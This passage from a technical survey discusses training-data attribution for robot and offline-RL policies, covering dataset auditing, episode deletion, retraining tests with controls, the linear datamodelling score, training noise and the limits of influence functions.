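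The owner first uses the dataset to train a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward after a given action in a given state. The owner also trains several "shadow" policies on the same data. Each shadow policy and the suspect agent then choose actions in the states of a recorded episode, and the critic scores those actions. If the suspect agent's scores fall within the normal range for the shadow policies, the episode counts as evidence that the agent was trained on the dataset. The owner combines the results from many episodes to decide whether it was.

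Du and colleagues report an accuracy above 95% and false-positive rates below 2.88%. Even a rate that low can matter if few of the tested policies used the data. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 policies, of which 50 used it. If the test detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 2.88% of the rest, it produces about 48 true positives and 27 false positives. The test also depends on the dataset leaving a distinctive mark on the policies trained on it. Two laboratories that record the same task with similar operators might produce policies that are hard to tell apart.

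The verdict shows only whether the dataset as a whole was used in training, whereas the tests for VLAs by Peng and colleagues also give results for single episodes.

### Deleting episodes from a trained policy

If an operator withdraws consent, the maintainers may have to remove the influence of that person's episodes from a trained policy, as well as the episodes themselves from the corpus. Retraining from scratch without them is the most reliable way. TrajDeleter (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims for a similar result by training the existing offline RL policy a little further.

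The unlearning method first lowers the policy's estimates of future reward for the episodes to be forgotten, while keeping them high for the rest. More training then brings the policy's performance on the remaining episodes back towards its original level. The method requires the policy's weights and both sets of episodes.

Gong and colleagues check the result with a membership test called TrajAuditor. It resembles ORL-Auditor but creates its shadow policies by fine-tuning the original policy, which takes less computation than training them from scratch. According to this test, TrajDeleter removed 94.8% of the targeted episodes on average. It took about 1.5% of the time full retraining would take.

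A policy can pass the test and still differ from one that never saw the episodes. Suppose the deleted episodes show one operator grasping cups, and the remaining episodes show other operators using the same grasp. A policy retrained without the deleted episodes would still grasp cups well. TrajDeleter pushes the policy to do worse in the deleted states, so it might make the policy avoid a good grasp. Comparing the policy before and after TrajDeleter is therefore a poor way to estimate what the deleted episodes had taught it. Judging the deletion by predicted rewards is also risky, since the procedure changes those directly.

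### Moving the methods to behaviour cloning

The methods differ in how much they depend on rewards and in the access they require:

| Method | Access needed | Output | Use with behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster removal | Training episodes and training code | One cluster for each decision | Retrain by cloning and leave rewards out of the embeddings |
| Behaviour segmentation | Training episodes and the policy's actions | One behaviour for each action | Works without rewards |
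| Example-based policy | Control over the policy's design | Weighted examples for each action | ABC works without rewards |
| ORL-Auditor | The dataset and the policy's actions in chosen states | A verdict on the dataset | Needs rewards to train the critic |
| TrajDeleter | Weights, deleted episodes and remaining episodes | A modified policy | Needs a substitute for predicted rewards |

Cluster removal transfers easily to behaviour cloning, but engineers would have to interpret its results differently. In one of Deshmukh and colleagues' maze examples, the method attributed a step downwards to an episode that ended in lava. An offline RL agent can learn from such an episode to turn away, but a cloned policy would only learn to repeat the steps into the lava. Distant episodes can also affect an offline RL agent by changing its estimate of future reward, while in behaviour cloning they affect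 the policy only through weights shared across states.

Robot demonstrations would give ORL-Auditor little useful information. DROID's rewards mark only the end of a demonstration, so a critic would mostly learn how close the robot is to finishing. Two policies that grasp objects quite differently could get almost the same scores. The action-error test by Peng and colleagues suits behaviour cloning better because it needs no rewards.

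For deletion, the closest equivalent would be to raise the behaviour-cloning loss on the unwanted episodes while keeping it low on the others. This has the same weakness as TrajDeleter, because a policy that was never trained on those episodes might choose the recorded actions anyway.

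## Testing whether an attributed episode caused the behaviour

If an attribution method identifies 40 episodes as the reason a robot drops cups, a policy trained without them should drop fewer. Engineers can test this by training that policy, but doing so takes a lot of computation. The result can also be misleading, because training runs differ by chance and removing an episode may have little effect if near-duplicates remain in the data. Most robot studies have instead trained a policy on the highest-ranked episodes and measured whether it succeeded more often, which is weaker evidence of causation.

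### Retraining with controls

For a corpus of, say, 2,000 episodes, a direct test compares agents trained on four datasets: the full corpus, and the corpus with 40 episodes removed, which are either the ones the attribution named, a random selection, or those most similar to the failed rollouts. Random removal shows how much the behaviour changes when any 40 episodes are missing. Removing similar episodes shows whether the attribution found anything that a similarity search would have missed. With five training runs per dataset, the test takes 20 runs, all with the same number of training steps. Engineers should count dropped cups as well as successes, because success can rise for unrelated reasons.

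Results without the random control are hard to interpret, as in the Seaquest experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) included this control in *MathaMAGICal*, a study of small language models learning arithmetic. The training text was half web pages and half arithmetic, in four formats. They took a model that had just begun to solve the test problems and continued training it with one kind of text removed at a time, with three runs for each. After random removal of the same amount of text, the model solved an average of 148 of the 200 problems. It solved 126 without isolated sums, 139 without code, and none without worked examples. The worked examples had the same layout as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly for the format.

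Testing one example at a time takes far more computation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test on the language model GPT-2, with only 1,024 training sequences. The researchers picked 50 sequences at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on the full data and 50 models that each left out one of the picked sequences, or 2,550 models in all. Models with the same seed shared their initial weights and data order, which reduces chance differences. With five seeds and a robot corpus of 160 episodes, removing each episode in turn would take 805 training runs.

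*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists other variations. One compares the effect of removing the examples with the highest and lowest scores with the effects of removing random examples and removing examples with scores near zero. Another counts how many high-scoring examples researchers have to remove before a prediction flips. For a game agent, that could be the number of episodes an engineer has to delete before the agent stops pressing a certain button.

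### Ten copies of one demonstration

Removing episodes one at a time can miss a cause. For example, training the earlier one-weight policy $a=\theta s$ on ten copies of (1,3) and ten of (1,1), with half the squared error as its loss, gives a best weight of 2, the average action. The policy therefore outputs 2 in state 1. Removing all ten (1,3) episodes would change that output to 1.

The average loss has a second derivative of 1, and the gradient for each copy of (1,3) is $2-3=-1$. The influence formula therefore predicts that deleting one copy lowers the weight by $1/20$. For $k$ copies, the summed scores predict a drop of $k/20$, but retraining lowers the weight by $k/(20-k)$.

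| Copies of (1,3) removed | Weight predicted by adding scores | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.950 | 1.947 |
| 5 | 1.750 | 1.667 |
| 9 | 1.550 | 1.182 |
| 10 | 1.500 | 1.000 |

The prediction for one copy is almost exact, but the effect is too small to make any single episode look responsible. If chance differences between training runs had a standard deviation of 0.05, engineers would need about eight pairs of runs for the effect of removing one copy to be twice its standard error. One pair would be enough to detect the effect of removing all ten copies.

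Adding up the scores underestimates the group's effect by half, because the ten copies supply half of the curvature. The error comes from extending a straight line too far. A more accurate derivative would not help, because the derivative in this example is exact.

Near-duplicates are common in robot corpora. The 4,500 LIBERO demonstrations that Dass and colleagues searched include 50 for each task. If a habit comes from all 50, each may get a modest score and rank below an unusual episode that has less effect than the 50 combined. Engineers should therefore group near-duplicates before testing and remove each group whole. They can start from a high-ranking episode and use a similarity search to find its relatives, including those with low scores. They then need to retrain without the group to test whether it caused the behaviour.

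### The linear datamodelling score

Instead of testing one group, researchers can test whether attribution scores predict the results of many different removals. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodelling score (LDS) for this purpose with TRAK. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, each missing the same fraction.
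2. Train a model on each subset and measure the behaviour, $F(S_m)$.
3. Predict the behaviour for each subset, $G(S_m)$, from the attribution scores.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measurements:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{G(S_m)\}_{m=1}^{M},\ \{F(S_m)\}_{m=1}^{M}\big)$$

Because the Spearman correlation compares rankings, an LDS of 1 means the method ranks the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Researchers usually average the LDS over many outputs.

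Scores can have a high LDS and still predict changes of the wrong size. In the example with ten copies, suppose each subset omits ten of the twenty episodes, including $j$ copies of (1,3). Retraining gives a weight of $3-0.2j$, while the scores predict $2.5-0.1j$. The LDS is 1 because the order is always right, but every predicted change is half the true one. Random subsets also rarely omit a whole group. The chance that ten random deletions include all ten copies of (1,3) is 1 in 184,756. If any one copy were enough to teach a robot a habit, ending the habit would require removing all ten, and an LDS test would almost never include that removal.

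An LDS test with 100 subsets and five training runs per subset takes 500 runs. Agia and colleagues trained about that many policies for their RoboMimic experiments, so such a test is feasible for small policies in simulation. Measuring success on a physical robot would be much slower, since testing each of the 500 policies 50 times would take 25,000 rollouts.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the LDS for two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah. Their policies were trained by online reinforcement learning, in which the policy collects new training data as it improves. The best scores were 0.19 for Ant and 0.22 for HalfCheetah, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that measures only gradient agreement. The rankings were therefore somewhat informative but far from accurate. In this setting, removing one training step also changes the data that the policy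 collects later, which does not happen in behaviour cloning on a fixed corpus.

### Planting a known source

Engineers can also create a behaviour whose source they know. For example, they could add 20 episodes in which the operator taps the table twice before picking up anything green, and train policies with and without them. If only the policies trained with those episodes tap the table, a sound attribution method should rank the 20 episodes highest for the tapping.

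A similarity search would pass this test too, because the planted episodes show the tapping. A harder test plants the cause in episodes that look different from the behaviour. The engineers could delay the gripper commands in every drawer episode and check whether the robot also starts to grasp cups late. If it does, and retraining on the original drawer episodes removes the delay, the method should trace the late cup grasps to the altered drawer episodes.

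Planted habits are likely to be stronger and more consistent than natural ones, so a method that finds them may still miss weaker causes. The table compares the resources each test needs, where $R$ is the number of training runs for each training set.

| Test | Training runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each of $n$ episodes | $R(n+1)$ | GPT-2, in *LoRIF* |
| Removing a named group, with random and similar controls | $4R$ | Robot studies of data selection include one or both controls but mostly measure overall success |
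| LDS with $M$ subsets | $MR$ | Ant and HalfCheetah, by Liu and colleagues |
| Planted source | $2R$ | Bedi's planted gripper faults, used to test quality scores |

### Differences between training runs

Two policies trained on the same episodes can behave differently because they started from different random weights or received the data in a different order. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts, where $f$ is the behaviour after a training run:

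$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first part, but the second comes from chance, so no method based only on the choice of data can remove it.

This noise also lowers the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, derive the effect for an ordinary correlation:

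$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation without training noise, and $\lambda$ is the variance between runs divided by the variance between subsets. The estimated $\lambda$ was 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With one run per subset, even a perfect method would score about 0.48 on the classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. With five runs, it would score about 0.77 and 0.96. A low LDS can therefore come from noisy training as well as from poor attribution.

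Estimating success rates from a limited number of rollouts adds noise. If the true success rates of the subsets vary by 5 percentage points around 50%, measuring each with 50 rollouts adds an error of about 7 points. With one policy per subset, that error alone gives a $\lambda$ of 2 and limits a perfect method to a score of 0.58.

Vary and colleagues correct for training noise by estimating it from as few as two runs per subset. Their correction reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs.

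Averaging over seeds shows how data affect a training procedure, which matters to engineers who plan to train a new policy. To investigate a robot that has already failed, researchers can instead fix all the randomness, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, and study how that particular model would have turned out with different data. The two approaches can give very different answers. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the blocks' rankings in different runs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The kinds of text with the strongest effects were much more consistent. If robot policies behave similarly, a claim about a group of episodes is more likely to hold in the next training run than a claim about one episode.

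Averaging over runs can also hide an effect. Suppose every policy trained on the full corpus succeeds in 60% of rollouts, but without one group of episodes, half the policies reach 90% and the rest 30%. The average is still 60%, but training has become unreliable. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore defines influence as a change in the whole distribution of trained models.

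### Doubts about influence functions

The one-weight policy has a single best weight, which training finds from any starting point, but a neural network's loss is non-convex and can have many minima. Suppose one minimum makes a robot pass an obstacle on the left and another makes it pass on the right, and the first few updates decide which one training reaches. Deleting an episode might then switch the robot from left to right, but an influence function computed at the left-hand minimum can predict only a small adjustment to the left-hand route.

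*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Their accuracy also depended on the test example and, for some networks, on whether training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) replied in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the procedures used to check the estimates may have caused the apparent fragility.

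Another reply is to accept the mismatch with retraining. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), influence functions in neural networks are often a poor guide to retraining but approximate another quantity well, the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained network and changes its loss on one example, while penalising changes to its weights and outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that this quantity remains well defined when training stops early or the Hessian has no inverse.

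The response function can help find mislabelled or influential examples. For a robot, it would describe how the existing policy changes when engineers push it to forget an episode but keep the rest of its behaviour. A policy trained without the episode could be quite different, so a good match to this function does not establish that the episode was necessary for the behaviour. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the method they use to approximate it.

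Results since 2025 show that approximation error explains much of the earlier inaccuracy. MAGIC computes exact metagradients through the whole training process. With training randomness fixed and a random 1% of the data removed, it reached an LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B language model, it reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. Its accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data, as expected of a linear prediction.

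Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The result predicts how removing any part of the training data would affect that output, but each additional output needs its own calculation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a method that is meant to cover many outputs at once. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that a small change in the data weights does not make the gradient jump.

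Even exact derivatives can fail over longer training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, differentiating through all 30,518 steps of one run produced numbers too large for the computer to represent and left 44.7% of the scores unusable. Limiting the size of the gradients gave an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the median LDS was at least 0.86. This gives some support to Dass and colleagues' decision to differentiate through only the last 100 steps of training, but such scores miss what an episode contributed earlier.

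### When fine-tuning follows pretraining

The effect of an episode also depends on when training uses it. If the one-weight policy starts at 2 and trains on (1,3) and then (1,1), with one update for each and a learning rate of 0.5, the weight goes to 2.5 and then 1.75. In the opposite order, it goes to 1.5 and then 2.25. Training on (1,1) alone gives 1.5, so (1,3) raises the final weight by 0.25 if it comes first and by 0.75 if it comes last.

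Pretraining can also change how much a model learns from later data. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues pretrained one model on code and another on web text, then trained both on the same arithmetic data for 800 steps. The code model solved 130 of the 200 test problems, while the web-text model solved only 26. Within the arithmetic stage, attribution scores predicted the effects of removing data almost perfectly, with an LDS above 0.99 for both models. But those scores could not explain the difference between the models, which came from pretraining.

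A retraining test has to restart from a point before the policy first trained on the episodes in question. To test a fine-tuning demonstration, engineers can restart from the pretrained weights and fine-tune without it. For a pretraining episode, they have to repeat pretraining without it and then repeat the fine-tuning.

MAGIC has a related limitation. It cannot attribute anything to the data used in the initial training steps that make training smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred of these steps were enough.

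### Better success is indirect evidence

If a policy improves after engineers remove the lowest-ranked half of its data, the ranking was useful, but its individual scores may still be wrong. The experiment tests only how the ranking splits the episodes into halves, because changing the ranks within the half they keep would leave the training data the same.

The improvement may also come from using less data. In *ATHENA*'s simulated tests, selecting episodes at random brought improvements too. If the number of training steps stays the same, a smaller set also means more passes over each episode. Dass and colleagues tested whether the policy trained on all the data had needed longer training. On five LIBERO tasks, its average success was 43.4% with the usual number of steps, 44.1% with twice as many and 38.4% with four times as many, so longer training did not help consistently.

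Rebalancing is harder to rule out. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed web text, the model solved 15 more problems than after random removal. But the removal also raised the share of arithmetic in the training data from 50.0% to 57.1%, so the gain does not show that the web text was harmful. A test in *ATHENA* could have the same problem. It used 1,650 demonstrations from a mixture of clean and randomised scenes. Training on the selected half raised success in clean scenes from 36.3% to 48.3%, but a change in the ratio of clean to randomised scenes might have caused that gain.

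A failure to improve also does not prove that the scores are wrong. With only five or ten tasks, every method tested in *ATHENA* did worse with half the data than with all of it, perhaps because there was too little data to remove half. A score might also correctly predict a change in an action when that change does not affect the outcome.

A stricter control would remove as many episodes of each type as the method did, but choose them at random within each type. In the Bookshelf experiment, for example, engineers could randomly delete as many horizontal pulls as CUPID did. If a policy trained on the remaining episodes did equally well, CUPID's scores for individual episodes would have added nothing beyond the finding that the corpus had too many horizontal pulls.
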